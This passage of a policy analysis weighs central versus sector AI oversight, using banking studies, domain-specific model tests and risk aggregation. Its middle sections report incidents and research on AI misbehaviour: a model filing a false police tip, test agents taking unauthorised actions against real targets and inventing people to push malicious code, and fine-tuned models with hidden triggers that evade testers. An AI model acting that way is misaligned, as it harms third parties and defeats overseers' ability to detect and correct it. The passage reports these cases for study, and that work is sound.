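One remedy is to turn soft information into hard information by asking everyone to fill in the same form. In *Hardening Soft Information*, Filomeni, Udell and Zazzaro (2016) tested this at a large European bank. Its loan officers answered a standard questionnaire about each company, and a computer turned the answers into part of a credit score. An officer who thought the score was wrong could propose to override it, with a written explanation that a unit at headquarters would review.

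Officers in branches further from headquarters gave more favourable answers to the questionnaire and proposed fewer overrides. Filomeni and colleagues suggest that these officers inflated scores in the less scrutinised part of the process to improve their bonuses and careers. Although the questionnaire made it easy for officers to send their opinions, managers trusted those opinions less when they came from further away. They approved less credit for a company with the same final score if the officer who scored it worked in a more distant branch.

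A central AI body could have the same trouble if it used a questionnaire to ask whether each hospital has adequate human oversight. Hospitals and their regulator would have reasons to answer yes, and they might never write down an unusual warning that doesn't fit the form.

Scoring can still help. DeYoung and colleagues (2008), cited by Filomeni and colleagues, found that loans to distant borrowers were more likely to default, but that credit scoring largely removed the difference. In a trial at a Colombian bank, Paravisini and Schoar (2013) found that credit committees were more likely to reach a decision when they had scores. A standard form seems to work best for facts that somebody can check. In AI oversight, these would include the model's version and the date of an update.

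Making one person answerable for a judgement can also make it more useful. Qian, Strahan and Yang (2015), in *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use*, examined 37,661 loans from a large Chinese state-owned bank. Before reforms in 2002 and 2003, groups of officers rated borrowers from 1 (riskiest) to 8 (safest), and no individual was responsible for the ratings. Afterwards, a named officer signed each rating, and the bank could hold that officer liable if an inaccurate rating led to a bad loan.

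| Borrower's rating | Repaid in full and on time, before the reform | Repaid in full and on time, after the reform |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (riskier) | 57.7% | 72.8% |
| 7 (safer) | 56.1% | 95.2% |

Before the reform, the difference between a rating of 3 and a rating of 7 gave the bank almost no information. Afterwards it was much more informative, and the bank began to use the ratings when it set interest rates. Improving a rating by four points lowered the interest rate by about 0.31 standard deviations. Officers also had a reason to be accurate, because those whose earlier loans had performed one standard deviation better were 23 percentage points more likely to be promoted.

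The reform reached every branch at around the same time, while the economy was growing quickly, so some of the improvement may have had other causes. The improvement was larger in coastal provinces, where the bank had better-trained staff and faced more competition.

The bank obtained better local judgement from its loan officers, while a committee chaired by the head of the branch still made the final decision on each loan. A central AI body could similarly ask for a medical product to be assessed by a named specialist at the health regulator, who would sign the assessment and whose past assessments the central body could look up. This might discourage vague reports, but it might also make specialists too cautious. Average ratings at the Chinese bank fell slightly after the reform even though borrowers' finances had improved.

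Frequent contact also seemed to help. For 2,597 of the loans, Qian and colleagues knew how long the loan officer and the branch head had worked together, on average 1.7 years. Each one-point improvement in a rating reduced the interest rate by about 0.09 percentage points, and each additional year together increased that reduction by about 0.03 percentage points. The ratings also predicted repayment better when the two had worked together longer. But the pairs were not randomly assigned, and officers whose ratings were reliable may have kept their posts longer.

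An earlier version of the study, *The Impact of Organizational and Incentive Structures on Soft Information* (Qian, Strahan and Yang, 2010), measured distance more directly, by whether a higher branch approved the loan. When one did, ratings had less influence on the loan's terms. But the bank tended to send riskier borrowers and cases from weaker branches to higher branches, so differences between the loans may explain part of this result.

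Liberti and Mian found that senior managers at a bank in Argentina discounted the judgement of experienced loan officers much less than that of newer ones. They defined experience as seven years at the bank. When they instead divided officers at the median of six years, the result was no longer statistically significant.

Familiarity also carries a risk, because two people who know each other well can agree to overlook a bad loan. Qian and colleagues cite a study of another Argentine bank by Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010), in which loan officers' ratings predicted default better when the officers expected to hand their borrowers to a colleague. Those officers had more reason to report bad news before their successor found it. For a central AI body, this suggests keeping the same contacts at each sector regulator for several years but occasionally sending someone new to check a product.

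### How far lending resembles AI oversight

In both settings, someone who has visited the site reports to someone who hasn't, and the report combines numbers with impressions. Specialist knowledge also appears to be valuable in lending, even when everyone has the same data. Blickle, He and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Based Pricing in Specialized Lending*, analyse competition between two banks with equally good data systems, one of which also has specialist information about the borrower. This extra information helps explain why specialised lenders charge lower interest rates yet have fewer bad loans. Similarly, a health regulator and a central AI office could make decisions of different quality from the same test results.

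A bank learns within a year or two whether a loan officer's judgement was sound, but an AI regulator may never find out whether a tutoring product left pupils with a false belief. This makes it much harder for the regulator to know whose reports to trust. The bank can also promote or dismiss the officer, while a central AI body would usually have no such power over the staff of a health regulator, which works under its own law. Both differences suggest that soft information, such as a specialist's judgement, would be harder to pass on in AI oversight than in lending.

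Technology could help specialist knowledge reach a central body. When the Indian bank sent a loan file outside the branch, it went by post, and the decision took about two months instead of ten days. A central body today could use a language model to search thousands of inspectors' notes for similar complaints, so inspectors would have to fit fewer details into a form. This would reduce the time spent reading but wouldn't give inspectors a reason to write candidly. A model that was too agreeable might also repeat the inspectors' mistakes.

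The lending studies are much more informative about *k* than about *b*. A small loan rarely harms other borrowers, so a bank loses little by letting the branch decide. When many products depend on one model, a local decision can affect people in other sectors, and none of these studies measures what a central body would gain by preventing such effects. They give good reason to expect a distant authority to neglect local judgement, but they can't show that sector regulators would make better decisions about a shared model.

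### A false tip in Philadelphia

Knowledge held at the centre can also fail to reach a sector. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip had been marked as spam. Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which covers actions its models had taken on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. According to Fortune, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

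Anthropic isn't a public central body, but it was in a central position because it ran the model and could examine what it had done. The police could judge how a false lead might affect a murder investigation, but even a very capable police technology unit would have had no obvious way to tell that an AI model had sent this one.

A date, a web address and the text of the tip would have been enough, and all three can be emailed without losing their meaning, so the missing information was not soft. The delay came from slow detection and reporting, which is a different problem from the one that Stein and Dessein describe. Better relations between specialists and a central office would have done little to shorten it. Monitoring that caught the model's action sooner, together with a duty to notify the affected organisation within a few days, would have addressed the delay more directly.

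Anthropic called the overall impact of the incidents minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In this case, the spam label probably limited the harm. A more convincing tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person during those two months. The Super Intelligence Force's planned early-warning system would help in such a case only if it also covered a model's unintended actions and someone in Washington then called the Philadelphia police.

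## Do tests of a model predict its safety in each sector?

If testing a model could show how it would behave in a hospital, a bank and a school, a central body could do most of the safety work without each sector's specialist knowledge, which is easily lost when passed to such a body. If not, someone would have to test the products in each sector. The main reason to start with the model is that, as Schwab and colleagues note, every system built on it inherits its capabilities.

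Older AI systems were easier to test, because engineers could check their predictions against data held back from training. A general-purpose model has no single task to test, so testers measure broad abilities such as reasoning, typically with multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. Wang and colleagues call the link between these abilities and real tasks "often quite tenuous".

A test might predict which of two models is safer, or how often a model will do harm. Most research compares rankings, checking whether models that do well on a general test also do well on a professional one. A regulator deciding whether a product may go on sale also needs to know the rate of harm, because the best model available may still not be safe enough.

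### Safety filters in finance

Many companies add a safety filter, a separate and usually smaller model that flags harmful requests and answers. Developers train most filters to recognise general dangers such as violence, sexual content and crime. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested four such filters on material from finance. The team, mostly Bloomberg staff, had people with backgrounds in security, engineering and finance try to provoke bad behaviour from systems that answer financial questions. This produced 10,400 requests, of which 5,898 were unsafe, and 7,340 answers, of which 772 were unsafe.

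In their standard settings, the filters caught 7% to 22% of the unsafe requests and 1% to 12% of the unsafe answers. Gehrmann and colleagues then added descriptions of the financial risks to the filters' instructions. With this change, the best filter, Google's ShieldGemma, caught 35% of unsafe requests but also flagged 33% of 649 ordinary business questions. If one request in 10,000 were malicious, the filter would block roughly 9,400 harmless requests for each malicious one it caught.

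Some of the gap comes from different definitions of harm. The Bloomberg list of risks includes recommending a share, passing on non-public information and discussing topics unrelated to finance. A general chatbot may be allowed to discuss shares if it adds a disclaimer, but a brokerage has to follow rules on advice. The filters' makers had not tried to cover most of these risks. But the filters also did badly on subjects they were built for, such as hate, weapons and self-harm. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 0.94 on Meta's own test and 0.34 on these subjects in the financial data. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a filter catches most harmful items and raises few false alarms.

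Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, found that general filters could do much better. Their test has 2,275 items from finance, medicine and law in which technical language hides the harm. One request asks how to obscure high "haircuts" in valuing assets. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's value to allow for risk, so the request is for help with misleading people. Both teams tested the same four filters on financial requests:

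| Filter | F1 in Gehrmann and colleagues' test | F1 in Choi and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| AEGIS (permissive version) | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.17 | 0.02 |

The results probably differ because the tests used different requests. Choi and colleagues had GPT-4o write harmful requests and sorted them into 13 broad categories such as fraud, which general filters partly cover. Gehrmann and colleagues used requests written by people and counted breaches of industry rules. ShieldGemma did worse on the test where the other filters did better, so a result on one financial test may not carry over even to another financial test.

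Choi and colleagues also built a specialised filter, which scored 93.3% on financial, medical and legal requests, compared with 84.4% for the best general filter. When they left examples from those fields out of its training, it still scored 85.3%, so general training accounted for most of its performance and the specialist examples added eight points. The medical and legal results are less certain because people with professional experience checked only the financial labels.

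The choice of filter can matter more than either kind of training. On one set of financial rules in *Poly-Guard* (2025), Microsoft's Azure filter scored zero in all 15 risk categories. Amazon's Bedrock filter averaged 0.68, with scores ranging from 0.35 to 0.94 across categories. A financial regulator would therefore learn very little from a lender's assurance that its product has a safety filter.

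### Medical advice

Most research on AI in medicine tests the models themselves rather than filters, which are only one part of a product. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025, revised 2026) used 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Specialists and other physicians rated 4,249 possible actions in these cases, from ordering a blood test to sending the patient to hospital. A model made a severe error if it recommended something that could seriously harm the patient or left out something essential.

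Among 28 recent models, the worst made a severe error in 22.6% of cases. More than 80% of severe errors were omissions. A multiple-choice medical exam is badly suited to finding omissions because it lists the right action among the answers, so it can't show that a model would leave it out.

Wu and colleagues compared the results with scores on general tests of reasoning and medical knowledge. A typical general test accounted for 53% of the variation in severe errors across all the models, but only 9% among the top half. General tests could separate weak models from strong ones but were little help in choosing among the strong ones.

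Correlations usually shrink when researchers look at a narrower range of scores, so this drop doesn't prove that the best models differ from the rest in some special way. The estimate is also rough, because with 14 models a figure of 9% is compatible with anything from a slight negative relationship to a fairly strong positive one. But hospitals mostly choose among the better models, so the narrow range is what matters to them. Models have also improved much faster on the general tests than on these cases.

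A test of the model can also miss what a product builder adds. In the revised study, clinical products that search medical literature before answering did better than the leading general models, so judging those products by a general model's results would have overstated their danger.

A product's safety also depends on the people using it. Wu and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 101 generalist doctors wrote plans for six cases each, some with help from GPT-5.4 and some without AI. The doctors did better with the model, but they often left out essential advice it had given them, a problem that no test of GPT-5.4 alone could have found. Adding all its recommendations to their plans would have produced higher scores than either the doctors or the model achieved.

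Other medical evidence is mixed. *LiveMedBench* (2026) compared models' scores in 38 specialties. Scores in cardiology, infectious disease, haematology, and lung and critical care medicine had correlations above 0.9 with one another, so a test in one of these fields would predict models' ranking in the others well. Scores in pathology and radiation oncology were less closely correlated with the rest. A health regulator might therefore need only one test for several specialties, plus separate tests for the few that differ.

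*FDARxBench* (2026) tested how well models reason about documents used to assess generic drugs. Scores had a correlation of −0.41 with scores on MedQA, a standard test of medical knowledge, and close to zero with scores on a general test of work tasks. The negative correlation is weak evidence because, with only ten models, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.8 and 0.3. Still, the results suggest that knowing medicine and drawing conclusions from a drug file are different skills.

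### Law exams and court cases

The strongest evidence in favour of general tests comes from law. *LegalScope* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models and model settings on 861 exam questions from four countries, then on 276 tasks based on 56 real Chinese judgments. Each task asked the model to argue for or against the court's treatment of an issue using a fixed set of facts. Exam and case scores had a correlation of 0.82 (approximate 95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.91), so exam results accounted for about two thirds of the variation in case scores. Even exams from the United States, whose legal system is very different, predicted the results on Chinese cases well.

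Much of this correlation depends on the weak models. The smallest, LLaMA 3.1 8B, came last by a wide margin on both tests. Among the 14 entries with the highest exam scores, the correlation is only about 0.25, calculated from Han and colleagues' published figures. The pattern is the same as in medicine, and just as uncertain because there are so few models.

It is also unclear how well the case scores measure good legal work, even though the test uses real cases. Han and colleagues used a version of GPT-5.5 to mark the answers. On the exams, where it had a reference answer, its marks agreed closely with those of human reviewers (a correlation of 0.91). On the cases, its agreement with two lawyers was only 0.31. It gave GPT-5.5 at its strongest setting 93 out of 100, while the lawyers gave it 78 and preferred a Qwen model. The lawyers marked only ten case tasks per model, so their ranking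 is tentative.

*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a much more specific weakness, which is that models sometimes apply the wrong version of the law. China's Civil Code replaced several older laws in 2021, but the older laws still govern many disputes about earlier events. For example, a court deciding in 2023 about a guarantee signed in 2016 may have to apply the law of 2016. Huang and colleagues collected 51,956 judgments and tested nine models on samples of 100 cases under the old law and 100 under the new, repeating the test four times.

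All nine models scored above 70% when the new law applied and below 25% when the old law did. They knew the law, since they identified which version a provision came from with 88% to 100% accuracy, but they wrongly applied the newer version when deciding cases. Scores on three well-known tests of science, academic knowledge and programming correlated strongly with one another, at 0.83 or more, but at only 0.15 to 0.19 with performance on the old-law cases. These correlations come from 10 to 13 model settings, so they can't rule out a moderate relationship. Still, a high general score doesn't ensure good performance on old-law cases, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored under 3% on them in every setting.

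A hint about how to choose between versions of the law often helped. With the weaker of two hints, GPT-5.4 at high effort rose from 24% to 42% on the old-law cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 reached only about 10%. A product builder could therefore reduce the problem without retraining the model, though how much would depend on the model, and someone with legal training would first have to think of testing for it.

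Results can also vary within one country's law. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 413 research questions about US law and accepted an answer only if it met every requirement and passed a check of its sources. Success rates differed between areas of law and were lower when the model had to reconcile conflicting authorities. Models that took more steps or cost more to run weren't reliably more accurate.

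### The same instructions with different models

A central body might respond by requiring every deployer to follow the same safety procedure. Johnson and Naimi (2026), in *When Agent Governance Helps*, tested a small version of this idea on AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. They placed the same written procedure, about 5,200 characters long, before each task. It covered how the agent should plan and check its work and which kinds of decision it should leave to people.

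The 75 tasks all came from American health-care administration. In prior authorisation, a doctor's office asks an insurer to approve treatment. In utilisation management, the insurer decides whether the treatment is justified. Care management means arranging support for patients with continuing needs. The table shows how much the procedure changed each model's average score on a scale from 0 to 1.

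| Model | Prior authorisation | Utilisation management | Care management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.06 | −0.25 | No usable result |
| Kimi 2.7-code | +0.06 | −0.02 | −0.19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Qwen3.6 (35B) | −0.11 | +0.08 | Not reported |

Gemini completed 32% of the prior authorisation tasks with the procedure and 12% without it, but the same procedure made it considerably worse at utilisation management. Johnson and Naimi suggest that a long procedure uses up capacity that a weaker model needs for the task. The Qwen model completed four of 20 tasks when given one sentence telling it to check that its changes had been saved, and two when given the whole procedure. This difference could easily be chance.

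Case-specific instructions sometimes worked better still. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 40% of prior authorisation tasks with the general procedure and 68% with a description of what a finished case should contain, drawn from the insurer's policy and published standards. In care management, it did better with the general procedure, completing 56% of tasks compared with 40%.

Most of these results rest on 25 tasks or fewer, with one attempt at each, and Johnson and Naimi call them exploratory. The procedure was also only text in a prompt, with no human approval or real enforcement. Still, the results are a reason for a central body to test any procedure on several models and kinds of work before requiring it. All three kinds of work tested belong to health-care administration, so even a health regulator couldn't assume that one procedure suited its whole field.

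### Faults that spread from one task to others

Some faults do cross between fields. In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

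The model did not become hostile when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class, so insecure code alone didn't explain the change. Betley and colleagues also trained a version to write insecure code only when a certain trigger appeared in the request. This version behaved badly on other subjects mainly when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know the trigger could have passed the model as safe.

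Later work repeated the effect with material closer to the concerns of sector regulators. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Some gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in very small models. But the rate varies considerably between models and training data, and most answers usually remain normal. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that training an affected model on a few hundred good examples could largely reverse the effect.

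These experiments changed a finished model, as companies do when they fine-tune one for a product. If a company trained a medical product on flawed advice, the damage could extend beyond medicine, but only within that product. A similar mistake by the developer could affect every product built on the model. A test of the developer's model would find only the developer's mistake, so someone would have to test the medical product again after fine-tuning, including on subjects outside medicine.

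Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026 gave a different kind of evidence that a fault can belong to the model. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge in 122 runs. The models had internet access, and the developers' filters against cyberattacks were switched off. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

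| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The models had similar tasks and conditions, so the difference suggests that something in Mythos 5 made such actions more likely. But the nine runs were not independent, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. The other five models had no incidents in 44 runs, but their true incident rate could still be several per cent.

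The test conditions also contributed. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions led the agent to believe it had to go beyond its task to solve the challenge, although agents sometimes broke the limits even when they had what they needed. AISI can't yet say how much the agents understood that they were acting on real targets, or how likely the behaviour is outside testing. The incident is therefore evidence of a tendency in the model, but it doesn't show that a hospital product built on Mythos 5 would deceive people.

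Finding this problem required early access to several models, permission to switch off their filters and enough skill to trace what the agents had done. Even so, staff learned of it from an alert about unusual internet traffic. A score showing how many challenges each model solved would not have revealed it.

### Which test finds which risk

The evidence supports a rough division of risks by the kind of test that can find them.

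| Risk | Test needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Help with cyberattacks or biological weapons | Model | The danger depends on what the model can do, whoever the customer is |
| An agent exceeding its limits | Model, with monitoring of its actions | AISI saw large differences between models on similar tasks |
| Breaking the rules of an industry | Sector | General filters missed most breaches in finance |
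| Applying an outdated or wrong version of a law | Sector | General scores hardly tracked this error |
| Leaving out essential medical advice | Sector | General tests barely distinguished between strong models |
| Staff ignoring good advice or accepting bad advice | Sector, with real users | The result depends on people as well as the model |
| Agreeing too readily with users | Both | The tendency can affect many products, but specialists must judge the harm |
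| Damage from narrow further training | Both | It can spread beyond the field and can arise after the developer's tests |

A model's tendency to agree too readily needs to be tested both centrally and in each sector, because standard tests can miss it, as Ibrahim and colleagues found with models they had made friendlier. A central tester could look for the tendency directly, and a hospital or school could then check which mistakes reached patients or pupils.

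The studies disagree most about how much general tests reveal. In law, exam scores predicted case scores well across 28 entries, but general scores barely predicted how models chose between old and new law. Both results can be true, because a broad measure of legal reasoning can miss a specific mistake that nearly every model makes. A central body could reasonably use general tests to reject weak models, but it would have a much weaker case for treating a high score as permission to use a model in medicine or law.

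Developers have since replaced many of the models in these studies, and the filters that Gehrmann and colleagues tested are even older. Newer models may lack some of these faults and have new ones. The comparisons between kinds of test are likely to stay valid longer than the scores.

Even if a sector needs its own test, specialists could write it and a central office could run it on every new model, provided that automatic marking is good enough. It may be in medicine, where Wu and colleagues found that their automatic marker agreed with physicians about as closely as the physicians agreed with one another. In law, the marker that Han and colleagues used often disagreed with the lawyers, so a central office would still need lawyers to read the answers. The trial with 101 doctors could not have been automated, because it measured how doctors used the advice.

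## How risks in separate sectors add up

Even if every sector regulator accurately reported the risk in its own field, someone would still have to work out the risk to the country as a whole, and would need more than those reports to do it. The total depends on whether failures in different sectors tend to happen together, which a regulator can't learn by studying one sector. Risk aggregation means combining separate risks into one estimate. Banks and insurers have practised it for decades, so most of the evidence on how well it works comes from finance.

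### The standard deviation of a total

The standard deviation of a loss measures how far the loss typically strays from its average. For two units with standard deviations *σ*₁ and *σ*₂, the standard deviation of their combined loss is:

- *σ* = √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² + 2*ρσ*₁*σ*₂)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two losses. At 1 they rise and fall in step, at 0 they show no such tendency, and below 0 one tends to offset the other, as life policies and annuities do for an insurer. If *n* units all have the same standard deviation *σ* and every pair has the same correlation, the formula becomes:

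- total = *σ*√(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρ*)

| Correlation between units | Total for ten units, each with standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 10 |

Even a weak correlation between units matters, because ten units form 45 pairs and each pair adds a little to the total risk. A correlation of 0.1 raises the total for ten units by 38%. For a hundred units, it more than triples the total, from 10 to 33.

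Each unit can measure its own *σ*, but not *ρ*. If ten units each accurately reported a *σ* of 1, the chief risk officer could not tell from these reports whether the firm's total was 3.2 or 10.

### Two loans that look safe

Banks often summarise a risk by its value at risk, the loss they expect not to exceed with a given probability, such as 95%. This measure can mislead even when the risks are independent. Two independent loans might each have a 4% chance of losing 100. Since each loan has a 96% chance of losing nothing, its value at risk at the 95% level is zero. But the chance that at least one of them defaults is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%, which is more than 5%. The value at risk of the pair is therefore 100, even though it is zero for each loan alone.

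If the loans always default together, the chance of any loss falls back to 4% and the value at risk of the pair returns to zero, although the bank could lose 200 at once. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, avoids this problem because it accounts for the size of the losses.

| | Value at risk (95%) | Expected shortfall (worst 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| One loan | 0 | 80 |
| Two independent loans | 100 | 103 |
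| Two loans that default together | 0 | 160 |

*Developments in Modelling Risk Aggregation* (2010), a review by the Joint Forum, an international group of banking, securities and insurance supervisors, reports that by 2009 some firms, especially insurers, had begun to replace value at risk with expected shortfall or similar measures. Value at risk ignores the size of losses less likely than a chosen threshold, while expected shortfall averages them. An AI regulator that asked each sector to report only risks above a fixed probability would have the same flaw as value at risk, because every sector could truthfully report nothing even when the chance of a failure in at least one of them was high.

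### Ten sectors and one model

Suppose that ten sectors each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in a given year. In the first case, the failures are independent. In the second, half of each sector's risk comes from a fault in a model that all ten share. This fault has a 0.5% chance of occurring each year and causes a serious failure in all ten sectors when it does.

| | Independent failures | Half the risk shared |
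|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk in each sector | 1% | 1% |
| Average number of failures a year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 9.6% | 5.4% |
| Chance of three or more | 0.011% | 0.5% |

The shared fault makes it about 44 times more likely that three or more sectors fail in the same year, but each regulator still correctly sees a 1% risk in its own sector.

Fewer years have any failures, because the failures now cluster, so the record would usually look better with a shared model than without one. The shared fault has a 95% chance of not occurring in a given decade, and the few failures in such a decade would look unrelated. A central body that estimated the correlation between failures from those ten years would probably conclude that there was none.

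A fault rarely affects every product equally, but uneven effects don't necessarily reduce the total risk. Suppose the shared fault is twice as likely, at 1% a year, but has only a 50% chance of causing a failure in each sector. Each sector's risk is still 1%, and the chance of three or more failures rises to about 0.95%, although the chance that all ten fail together becomes very small.

These percentages are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. The mathematician Paul Embrechts and several co-authors have studied how to find the best and worst possible totals when the separate risks are known but the links between them are not. In the example with ten sectors, the chance of three or more failures in a year would be zero if no two sectors ever failed in the same year. The highest possible chance is 3.3%, which would require sectors to fail only in groups of three. An average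 of 0.1 failures a year would then mean one such group every 30 years.

So ten accurate reports of 1% are consistent with a true figure anywhere from zero to 300 times what it would be if failures were independent. Finding out which products run on which model would narrow this range a good deal, while better testing within each sector would hardly narrow it.

### How banks combine their risks

Rosenberg and Schuermann (2004), in *A General Approach to Integrated Risk Management with Skewed, Fat-Tailed Risks*, measured the error that can come from simply adding risks together. They modelled a typical large international bank with three kinds of risk: market risk from changing prices, credit risk from borrowers who default, and operational risk from events such as fraud and system failures. They joined the three with copulas, mathematical functions that specify how losses depend on one another,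 including how often extreme losses coincide.

Simply adding the three risks typically overstated the total by 30% to 40%. A much easier method than the full calculation came surprisingly close to its result. It takes the formula for the standard deviation of a total and replaces each *σ* with that unit's estimate of an extreme loss. For three risks of 100 with correlations of 0.3, this method gives a total of 219, whereas simple addition gives 300, which is 37% too high.

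In the loan example, by contrast, addition gave a total that was too low. The results differ because a large bank's losses vary fairly smoothly, while a single loan either defaults or doesn't. Serious AI failures may be more like the single loan, at least until there are enough of them to show a pattern, so a central body that added up sector reports might understate the total risk.

The shortcut also needs a reliable correlation, but the Joint Forum found little confidence in the ones firms were using. Its working group interviewed firms in North America, Europe and the Pacific between April and September 2009, shortly after the financial crisis. Correlations calculated from past data mostly reflected normal times and gave little information about crises. Few users believed that events with a 0.1% yearly probability in their models would happen only about once in a thousand years.

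Raising the correlations to be safe did not fully solve this. One participant told the Joint Forum that even a correlation of 1 might miss the interaction between market and credit risk, because the same forces drive both. Similarly, a hospital might plan to send patients to neighbouring hospitals if its AI system failed, and its risk estimate would assume that those hospitals were working normally. If they all used the same model, their systems could fail together, and the combined harm could exceed the sum of their separate estimates.

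Some firms calculated that spreading their business over different activities reduced their risk by up to 60%. But the figure changed with choices that had no effect on the real risk, such as how many risk categories a firm used. Business managers complained when a model made their unit look risky and tended to keep quiet when it made the unit look safe. Sector regulators might do the same if a central body's estimates affected their budgets or powers.

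Most supervisors said they did not rely much on these models when judging whether a firm had enough capital, though they thought the models had some use. The Joint Forum found no evidence that the models had contributed to any failure in the crisis. Many firms had built them to compare projects, which requires only relative risks, and then used them to judge whether the whole firm would survive. A flawed central model can also understate the danger for everyone who relies on it, as JPMorgan's did in 2012.

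Several insurers preferred to use scenarios. They chose an event, worked out what each part of the firm would gain or lose, and added up the results. This method makes the common cause explicit, so nobody has to estimate a correlation from years in which nothing went wrong. But it depends heavily on judgement in choosing events and working out their effects.

Scenarios suit AI oversight better than the correlation formula does. A central body could describe an event, such as a widely used model starting to agree too readily with its users or going down for three days, and ask the health, finance and education regulators to estimate the damage in their own sectors. This exercise would still miss any fault that nobody had imagined, which is why some firms also ran it backwards, starting from their own collapse and asking what could cause it.

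### Getting the figures to the centre

Even a good method for adding up risks needs data. The financial crisis that began in 2007 showed that large banks' computer systems were inadequate for managing risk across the whole firm. In January 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banking supervision, published BCBS 239, a set of principles for collecting and reporting risk data. Eleven of the principles apply to banks and cover matters such as governance, accuracy, completeness and speed.

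The Basel Committee's latest count, *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023), found that only two of 31 of the world's most important banks complied fully with every principle, based on supervisors' ratings from June 2022. This was nearly ten years after the principles were published and seven years after banks were expected to comply. No principle had been fully adopted by all 31 banks. In the previous assessment, no bank had complied fully.

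Banks' average rating, on a scale from 1 to 4, rose by only 0.03 between 2019 and 2022, according to a PwC calculation reported by GARP (2026), an association of risk managers. Average ratings for governance, timeliness and the accuracy of reports fell slightly. Supervisors in certain countries had begun to inspect banks more strictly, which may explain some of the decline.

The Basel Committee blames old and fragmented computer systems, manual work, small budgets and inattentive boards. Several banks lacked a common vocabulary for their data or could not trace a figure back to its origin. The Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026), a January newsletter, gives no new count but finds that banks still have difficulty tracing data and producing special reports in a crisis. ECB Banking Supervision (2025) also renewed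 its focus on long-standing weaknesses in banks' risk reporting.

This is discouraging for a central AI body. Most of these banks fell short even though each had a single board in charge. A national AI body would have to collect information from thousands of separate organisations, many of which don't know which version of a model their supplier uses.

However, the AI body could start with much less data than a bank, which has to combine millions of changing positions, sometimes within hours. It could begin with a fairly simple register of important products and their model versions, provided developers and product builders were required to keep it up to date.

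### Shared mistakes in different models

A government could try to reduce the correlation by encouraging hospitals, lenders and schools to buy from different developers. This would help against a faulty update, because two developers are unlikely to release the same fault at the same time. It would help less if their models tended to make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using language models' existing answers to multiple-choice questions. One set covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, and another covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

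| Set of models | Same wrong answer, on average | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 71 models | 60% | 33% |
| 349 models | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed with each other more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. In one case, a Google model and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A regulator that counted suppliers would have treated the two models as separate.

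Random guessing is a lenient baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. A strong model's few mistakes may be mostly on questions with a nearly correct option or an error in the answer key. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers as equally wrong.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) takes the objection further and argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one compares. For example, suppose two unrelated models each answer 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones correctly, so each scores 70% on a test with equal numbers of both. If all the questions were equally hard, the models should both be right or both be wrong on 58% of them. With this mix of easy and hard questions, the figure rises to 66%, even though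 the models are unrelated.

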